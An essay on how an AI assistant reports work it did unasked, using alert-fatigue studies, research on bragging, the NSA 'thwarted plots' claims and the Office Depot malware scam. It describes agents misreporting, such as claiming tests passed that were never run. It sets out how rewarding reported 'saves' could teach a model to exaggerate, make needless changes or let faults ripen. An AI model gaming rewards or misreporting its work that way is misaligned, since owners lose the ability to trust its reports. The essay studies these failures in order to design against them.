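Every report takes the owner's attention, and people who get reports often learn to stop reading them. Medicine has the best data on this because hospital computers warn doctors about risky prescriptions and record what the doctors do next. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

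Overriding an alert can be reasonable. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji and colleagues, 2014) examined 157,483 alerts and found that prescribers overrode about 53% of them. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about 53% appropriate, which suggests that many alerts weren't worth following. But nearly half of the reviewed overrides were mistakes, and a habit of dismissing useless alerts is one likely reason.

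Repetition seems to make people less receptive to alerts. In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians, who became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder they received during a patient's visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders repeated earlier ones for the same patient.

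Something similar happens when people work with AI agents. In *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026), which takes its title from one of the participants, software engineers paid close attention while a coding agent was planning its work, then lost interest as it produced more output.

Unlike a drug alert, a report of a finished renewal doesn't require an urgent decision. Ignoring a drug alert may harm a patient, but the owner's shop will still work on Saturday if they ignore the report. That probably makes the report even easier to ignore, but it also means the assistant seldom has to interrupt anyone. If an interruption takes two minutes and the owner's time is worth $60 an hour, each notice costs $2. The $1,800 that the renewal is worth on average doesn't justify that cost, because the renewal has already happened and is worth the same whether or not the owner reads about it. The notice has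 to provide $2 of some other benefit, for instance by prompting the owner to get automatic renewal repaired or by stopping them from removing useful access.

### Four ways to report a renewal

An assistant can send a notice as soon as it acts, add a line to its summary of the job, list the work it did unasked in a weekly or monthly digest, or keep a log for anyone who wants to look.

| Form | What it does well | Where it fails |
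|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice | Lets the owner object or undo the action quickly | Interrupts, and frequent notices teach people to ignore them |
| Line in the task summary | Reaches the owner when they are already reading about the job | Easily left out or buried among other details |
| Periodic digest | Puts many small fixes in one message, including checks that found nothing | Comes late, and may become a routine count that nobody reads |
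| Log read on demand | Holds evidence for an owner who doubts the claim | Few owners will open it |

Developers already mix these forms. The phone assistant described in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) decides whether to propose a task immediately, add it to a passive to-do list or stay silent, and it can also prepare a scheduled morning brief. Most of these are offers of future help, but an assistant could sort its reports of finished work the same way.

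One advantage of the task summary is that developers commonly rely on it, but current summaries leave out a lot. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. A typical session contained 59 actions, and the agent's final message typically made four claims about them. On average, the message referred to about one action in eleven. Some omission is sensible, because a summary that mentioned every action would be as long as the log.

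An assistant may be especially likely to leave an unasked certificate renewal out of its final message. When agents departed from their stated plans, their final messages tended to resemble the plan more than what they had done, and renewing a certificate departs from a plan to add a form field. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared broad types of action, such as reading and writing files, so they didn't test this directly. Still, a developer who wants owners to hear about unasked work should probably require the assistant to report it.

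Summaries can also claim too much. One agent wrote that all tests had passed when its log showed that it had run none. A report of a prevented outage therefore needs some support from outside the assistant's own account, such as a server log entry, for the same reason that a bare notice leaves the owner's belief in a fault at 50%.

Few people will look for that support. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026), scientists could see an AI reviewer's checks of their agent's work. In 18 observed cases involving these checks, they glanced at them 13 times and inspected them closely only four times. They said the agent's plain-language explanations increased their trust more than the reviewer's checks did, though different people rated the explanations and the checks. A log is still worth keeping. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?*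 (2026) wanted clearer records for auditing agents, and six of them didn't consider agents transparent at all. One trusted the tool but said that this trust "doesn't mean it does what it claims to".

A line in the task summary could read:

> The order form now has a gift-message field. I also renewed the shop's security certificate by hand, because it was due to expire on Saturday and automatic renewal had failed three times, most recently at 2 a.m. today (server log: "renewal failed"). The manual renewal took 12 minutes and added $10 to the bill. The hosting company might also have caught the problem. Automatic renewal still needs repair.

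A monthly digest could cover the same renewal along with everything else:

> In March, the assistant did some work you didn't request. It renewed your certificate once, after automatic renewal failed three times. There was an estimated 90% chance that the shop would otherwise have closed. It also made 41 backups before edits, none needed so far, and checked the server 12 times, finding nothing wrong in 11 of those checks. This work added $10 to your bill. In Settings, you can change what the assistant does without asking.

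For a single important fix, the evidence better supports the summary line. It explains why the job took longer and cost more, and in Buell and Norton's experiment, people who had waited gave higher ratings when the hidden work was explained. It also describes the work itself, which helped the sandwich maker more than an introduction alone did. The owner reads it while the log entry is recent and has months to get automatic renewal repaired before the next expiry date.

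The alert research supports using a digest for small, frequent precautions. An owner who received 41 separate messages about backups could easily miss the one about the certificate. A digest can also include the 11 checks that found nothing, which gives the owner a fairer idea of how often the work matters and makes the message look less like an advertisement. By the sixth month, though, the digest may be so familiar that the owner overlooks it, like the number of blocked trackers. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) draws a compatible principle from earlier research on agents, which is to give people an overview, let them check individual steps, and be selective, because showing more also takes more of their attention.

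Nobody seems to have compared the two forms directly. A developer could compare them without withholding any fixes, by randomly assigning owners to receive summary lines, digests or only a log. Opening rates would show which form people read. If all the groups were offered the setting at the bottom of the digest, their choices would show whether reading the reports made them more willing to let the assistant act unasked the following month.

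## When a report of an averted problem becomes self-promotion

When an assistant tells a shop owner that it has saved the shop, it also advertises itself. People who do good deeds have the same difficulty. Nobody gives them credit unless they mention what they did, but others may then suspect that they did it for the credit.

### Jeff and the food bank

*The Braggart's Dilemma* (Berman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) measured this in seven studies about a fictional man named Jeff. In the first, 201 Americans imagined running into Jeff, a colleague, and walking past a group collecting money for a food bank. Half of them read that Jeff gave $20. Everyone later saw a Facebook post in which Jeff either mentioned the donation or said he was going to his favorite restaurant, and rated how altruistic he was from 1 to 7.

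| | Jeff posts about the donation | Jeff posts about the restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Participant didn't know about the donation | 5.38 | 4.63 |
| Participant saw the donation | 5.24 | 5.72 |

The post raised Jeff's rating by 0.75 points when people didn't already know about the donation and lowered it by 0.48 when they did. The results were almost the same when 148 students judged a Jeff who wore a button about the donation. Berman and colleagues propose that a boast tells people about the good deed but also suggests that the person wanted credit for it, so if people already know about the deed, the boast only suggests that the person wanted credit.

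Berman and colleagues define bragging as telling others anything good about yourself, in any tone. By that definition, Jeff's plainly worded post, "Just donated $20 to the food bank", is a boast. An assistant therefore can't count on plain wording to avoid suspicion.

In several of the other studies, the penalty shrank or disappeared. Jeff the investment banker gained half a point by mentioning at a dinner party that he had volunteered at a soup kitchen. Jeff the social worker neither gained nor lost by mentioning it, probably because people already assumed he was generous but hadn't heard about the soup kitchen.

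Having another reason to mention a good deed also helped. In one study, 300 people saw Jeff give $20 to the Red Cross. They rated his altruism at 5.80 if he then posted about going to the movies, and at 4.95 if he posted about the donation. If he added "and you should too!" with a link, the rating was 5.51, so asking others to donate removed about two-thirds of the penalty.

Boasting about an achievement carried no such penalty. People who saw Jeff finish a 10-kilometer race thought him just as athletic if he posted about it afterwards, while people who saw him volunteer thought him less generous if he posted about that. The result was the same when the race was a marathon. Wanting attention is a poor motive for charity, but it has no bearing on athletic ability.

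Berman and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a boast aroused less suspicion when it answered a question. *How to Share Prosocial Behavior without Being Considered a Braggart?*, which draws on Twitter data and an experiment, recommends also crediting someone else involved, such as the organizer of a charity event.

### Judging an assistant like Jeff

All seven studies asked people to judge another person, so applying their results to an assistant is an inference. The race result is the most encouraging one for an assistant. Renewing a certificate mainly takes competence, and an owner who finds the report a little vain has no reason to think the assistant is worse at that task.

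The owner may still wonder about the developer's motives, since a company that sells an assistant by subscription has an interest in telling customers how much they need it. If the owner takes the renewal as a sign that the company looks after its customers, a boastful report could weaken that impression, just as Jeff's post made him seem less generous.

The unknown donation most closely matches a silent fix, because the owner doesn't know about the renewal either, so the first report should earn more credit than silence would. Later ones may earn less. Berman and colleagues expect that people who keep mentioning their good deeds will eventually harm their reputations, though they didn't test this. An assistant that reports an averted problem every month could harm its reputation in the same way.

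Participants who hadn't seen the donation rated Jeff higher after reading the post, so most of them presumably believed that the food bank had got its $20, even if they doubted his motives. But the owner has to wonder both about the assistant's motives and about whether it prevented anything, because the report describes an outage that never happened. Two cases from outside AI show how far such claims can depart from the evidence when the audience can't check them.

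### Fifty-four plots

In June 2013, newspapers revealed two surveillance programs run by the US National Security Agency (NSA). One collected records of nearly all American phone calls, showing who had called whom and when, but not what they said. The other collected the emails and calls of particular foreigners abroad. Officials defended both by describing the terrorist attacks the programs had helped prevent.

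ProPublica's *Claim on Attacks Thwarted by NSA Spreads Despite Lack of Evidence* (2013) traces how that claim grew. Much of the growth is visible in one speech by the NSA's director, *Remarks by GEN Keith Alexander* (Alexander, 2013).

| Date in 2013 | Speaker | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| June 18 | Alexander, to a House committee | The programs gave "critical leads to help prevent over 50 potential terrorist events" |
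| Late June | Alexander, early in the speech | In 54 cases the programs "contributed to our understanding", and in many they helped disrupt plots |
| Late June | Alexander, later in the same speech | "We have defended the nation 54 times" |
| July | A slide at another of Alexander's talks | "54 ATTACKS THWARTED" |
| July | The chair of the House Intelligence Committee | The programs "stopped and thwarted terrorist attacks" 54 times |
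| August | A congressman, asked about the phone records | The program had interrupted 54 plots in the United States |

By Alexander's own figures, 42 of the 54 cases were plots and the other 12 involved support for terrorism, such as sending money. Only 13 had any connection to the United States. The phone records had contributed to 12 cases, and the program aimed at foreigners had contributed to 53. The congressman therefore credited the phone records with more than four times as many cases as they had contributed to.

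Few people could check the claim because the list of cases was secret. Senator Patrick Leahy, who had read it, told Alexander at a hearing in October that the cases "weren't all plots and they weren't all thwarted". Alexander agreed that they weren't all plots. The Washington Times (2013) reported that he also conceded that the phone records had foiled only one or perhaps two plots.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent government board with access to classified files, then examined the 12 cases. Its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) found no case in which the phone records had directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. In one case the records had arguably helped identify an unknown suspect. He had sent money to a foreign terrorist group but wasn't planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI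 might have found him anyway.

The records had been useful in smaller ways. In seven of the cases they added or confirmed details about people the government already suspected. In five they showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no apparent American connection, which saved investigators from following false leads. The board thought these benefits too small to justify collecting nearly everybody's phone records.

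Both programs were "used" in the case of a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, but the phone records made little difference and got too much credit. In the speech, Alexander described how they had linked the main plotter to a man in New York. According to the board, the FBI already knew about that man from other sources. The other program made much more difference, because it had intercepted the email that revealed the plot.

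The claim had some basis, however. In a later report on the program aimed at foreigners, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the program had provided the first lead to unknown terrorists or plots in about 30 cases and supported existing investigations in about 20 others. Rappler quotes one board member, Elisebeth Collins Cook, rejecting the majority's analysis of how well the phone records program worked. The board itself accepted that an intelligence tool can be valuable without supplying the decisive clue, because investigators usually build a case from many small pieces.

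So the officials could have made the respectable claim that one program had often given the first warning of a plot. They weakened it by combining the two programs in one total and counting every contribution as a rescue. An assistant's monthly digest would make the same mistake if it reported "14 problems prevented" when one was an expiring certificate and the other 13 were backups that nobody needed.

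### The computer check-up that found malware

In the surveillance case, most of the exaggeration came from dropping qualifications. A cruder case came in 2019, when the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, accused the retailer Office Depot and its software supplier, Support.com, of tricking customers into paying for computer repairs.

The stores offered a free check-up with a program called PC Health Check. It began with four questions, such as whether the computer ran slowly or often crashed. According to the FTC, if the customer answered yes to any of them, the program reported symptoms of malware (harmful software), whatever the scan found. It then displayed a button leading to recommended repairs, which could cost hundreds of dollars.

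An employee complained to head office in 2012, writing "I cannot justify lying to a customer", but the company kept using the program until late 2016. The Miami Herald reported that the two firms paid $35 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the accusation. The FTC later sent refund checks averaging $63.35 to 541,247 people.

A customer had little chance of discovering the trick, because a computer with no malware before the repair also had none afterwards, so the repair seemed to have worked. The diagnosis was also believable if the computer was slow, since malware can slow a computer down, though so can age or a full disk.

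Office Depot suspended the program after a Seattle television station reported that stores were claiming to find malware on brand-new computers, according to the FTC's guidance for other companies. A developer could likewise test an assistant on systems whose condition is known, by setting up 20 practice shops with expiring certificates and working automatic renewal, then counting how often the assistant reports that it prevented an outage. The count should be zero, and an assistant that claims to have prevented several outages is misreading the evidence or ignoring it.

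### What an assistant could learn from rewards for saves

The stores pushed their staff to make sales, which is a simple explanation for the false warnings. An assistant earns no commission, but training can have a similar effect. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts at a task and adjust the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. If reporting a prevented problem raises the score, the model will tend to report more of them, whether or not it wants credit.

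AI agents already overstate their work at times. One coding agent, for example, reported that tests had passed when it had never run them. That claim didn't concern a prevented harm, and nobody established what caused it, but it shows that developers can't assume an agent's account of its own work is accurate.

Rewarding reported saves could teach a model at least four bad habits.

| Habit | Why it would score well | Evidence |
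|---|---|---|
| Exaggerating the danger | A claim to have saved $4,000 beats an honest estimate of $1,800 | Agents have made false claims about their work, but not as a known result of this reward |
| Making needless changes | A certificate with two months left counts as a save if the assistant renews it | Inferred from the incentive |
| Leaving problems to ripen | A rescue on Friday looks more impressive than one a month earlier | Inferred from the incentive |
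| Treating symptoms | A fault that nobody repairs can be "prevented" again every three months | Inferred from the incentive |

The last habit could make an assistant's reports more impressive. At a shop where a log proves that automatic renewal has failed, each renewal by hand averts $3,600 of harm. An assistant that keeps renewing by hand can report $14,400 of averted harm a year. If it gets the automatic system repaired after the first renewal, it can report $3,600 only once, although the owner is much better off.

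A safeguard that rewards only the saves that come with evidence could make the third habit worse. Suppose automatic renewal makes its first attempt a month before a certificate expires, and the developer rewards a renewal only if the log shows failed attempts. An assistant that renews the certificate five weeks before it expires gets no reward, because no attempt has failed yet. If it waits until the last day, half of the shops will have a log of failures, and it can claim an average of $1,800 per shop.

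Waiting is worse for the owners. If the assistant misses the deadline at 2% of the shops, its average claim falls only from $1,800 to $1,764, so waiting still scores far better than acting early. But owners lose an average of $36 each from outages that an early renewal would have prevented. They also have less time to fix any problem with the new certificate.

The developer could avoid this by giving the assistant a way to get the evidence early. Where the issuer allows trial renewals, a failed trial five weeks before the deadline is about as informative as a failed attempt on Friday. The developer could also reward the assistant for how the shops fare compared with a holdout group, and not for the message. That removes the reason to exaggerate or to let a fault develop, though the developer would need many shops to measure the effect.

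Any score based on owners' ratings has a weaker version of the same problem, because owners read the reports before they rate. If owners respond to displays of effort as the flight searchers did, a model could raise its ratings more easily by describing its checks at length than by doing better checks.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers have written rules that bear on some of this. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, describes how the company wants its models to behave. The latest version, announced in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

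Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty and transparency as covering what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. An assistant that follows this rule would tell the owner about the certificate renewal and what the log showed, and would add that the hosting company might have caught the fault.

An assistant supports human agency when it strengthens people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, for example by explaining in its report how to repair automatic renewal. Telling the owner to leave all such worries to the assistant weakens that ability, even if every fact in the report is correct, because it encourages the owner to rely on the assistant for a job that a repaired server would do by itself.

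The rules are less clear about whether the assistant should have renewed the certificate. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the version in force earlier in 2026, OpenAI expects an agent to fill in details missing from its instructions while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. The owner asked only for a form field, so renewing the certificate is a side effect. If the assistant sees the expiry date and does nothing, the shop closing is a side effect too. Faithfulness to the owner's intent favors keeping the shop open, and respect for human agency favors asking first if the owner is available.

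In the same explanation, OpenAI commits to optimizing responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the service that doesn't benefit the user. That would rule out a report written mainly to stop the owner from canceling a subscription. It would still allow a useful report that also has this effect, and the owner can't easily tell the two apart.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Reporting a prevented outage is a fairly difficult case, because the same sentence can inform the owner and flatter the assistant. A published rule also only describes what OpenAI wants, so finding out whether its models follow it would take tests like the one with 20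 sound shops.

### Telling the owner anyway

A good reply to most of this suspicion is that an assistant has a duty to report any change it makes unasked, and that any credit the report brings is a by-product. Without the report, the user can't check the change or undo it. In the earlier example, where a faulty renewal blocked a shop's checkout, the owner would have known where to look if they had known about the new certificate.

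This clearly justifies telling the owner that there is a new certificate. The report should also include the evidence of the risk of an outage. The owner could reverse the renewal without knowing about that risk, but they need to know why the assistant acted in order to judge whether to keep the change or allow another like it.

The assistant has a duty to report a renewal because it changed something, whether or not the change did any good. That includes renewals that turn out to have been unnecessary and the one that broke the checkout. Suppose one owner runs all 50 shops, and the assistant mentions a renewal only when a log proves that the automatic system had failed. The owner will read about roughly 25 justified renewals and may conclude that the assistant is never wrong to step in, even though automatic renewal was working at the other 25 shops and one renewal did damage. Such selective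 reporting would promote the assistant even if every message were true.

The owner doesn't have to settle whether the developer designed even a complete set of reports to win customers, as a skeptic might suspect. It's enough that the reports would look the same if there were no credit to win. One way to check a sentence is to imagine that the hosting company had renewed the certificate and the assistant was only passing on the news. The message would still include "The automatic system failed three times" but not "I saved your weekend."

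Jeff's appeal for the Red Cross suggests that a report with a visible purpose will also arouse less suspicion. "Automatic renewal still needs repair" gives the owner something to do and the assistant a reason to write. The Red Cross post still did slightly worse than saying nothing about the donation, so some suspicion might remain. Unlike Jeff, though, an assistant that has changed the server can't keep quiet without causing problems for someone.

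The duty to report doesn't require a separate message for every backup, since a digest or log can cover small changes that are easy to reverse. A full report also doesn't excuse an action that should have waited for permission. If the assistant finds the expiry date on Tuesday while the owner is online, it can ask before acting.

### Two reports of the same renewal

The disclosure argument leads to five practical tests for reporting an unasked action. The owner needs to know what changed so they can check the action. They need the evidence of risk and an honest account of the uncertainty to judge whether it was sensible, and instructions for reversing it if they disagree. The report should leave out praise for the assistant because it helps with none of these.

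Here is a boastful report of the renewal:

> Great news! While adding your gift-message field, I detected a critical threat and saved your shop from a devastating weekend outage, protecting $4,000 in sales. I'm always watching over your site, so you never have to worry.

A plain one could read:

> The gift-message field is working. Without being asked, I also replaced the shop's security certificate, which was due to expire on Saturday. The server log shows three failed automatic renewals. The shop would probably have closed, though the hosting company might have caught the fault in time. You can switch back to the old certificate under Security until it expires. Could you ask the hosting company to repair automatic renewal before June? You can turn off unasked renewals in Settings.

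| Test | Boastful report | Plain report |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Never mentions the certificate | Names the certificate and says the owner didn't request the change |
| What is the evidence of risk? | "A critical threat" | The expiry date and three failures in the log |
| How uncertain is it? | Treats the outage and the full loss as certain | Says the shop would "probably" have closed, and why it might not have |
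| How can the owner undo it? | No information | Explains how to restore the old certificate and stop future renewals |
| Is there any praise? | Almost nothing else | None |

The boastful report is right that the shop was in danger and that an outage would have cost $4,000. But even with the log, the renewal was worth only $3,600 on average. The report's last sentence may do more harm than the $400 exaggeration. An owner who isn't worried won't get automatic renewal repaired, and the shop will be in the same danger in three months if the owner has switched to another assistant by then.

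The plain report leaves out the money. A figure of $3,600 would pass the tests if it came with its assumptions, but most owners know better than the assistant what a closed Saturday would cost them. The figure could also lose its qualifications when someone copies it from a single report into a monthly digest and then onto the developer's website.

A report can pass all five tests and still mislead. Three failed renewals in a log are good evidence of a fault, but the assistant might have caused it, for instance by changing a server setting the week before. A developer can guard against this by having the assistant include in the report its recent changes to the same part of the server. An owner who reads that the assistant edited the renewal settings on Monday and that renewal started failing on Tuesday can then ask whether the edit caused the failures.

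Some owners will want to know more, especially when deciding whether to keep paying for the assistant. If an owner asks what the assistant has done for the shop this year, it can give its best estimate of the harm it averted, along with the renewals that weren't needed and the mistakes it made. In the research on boasting, people were less suspicious of good news given in answer to a question.
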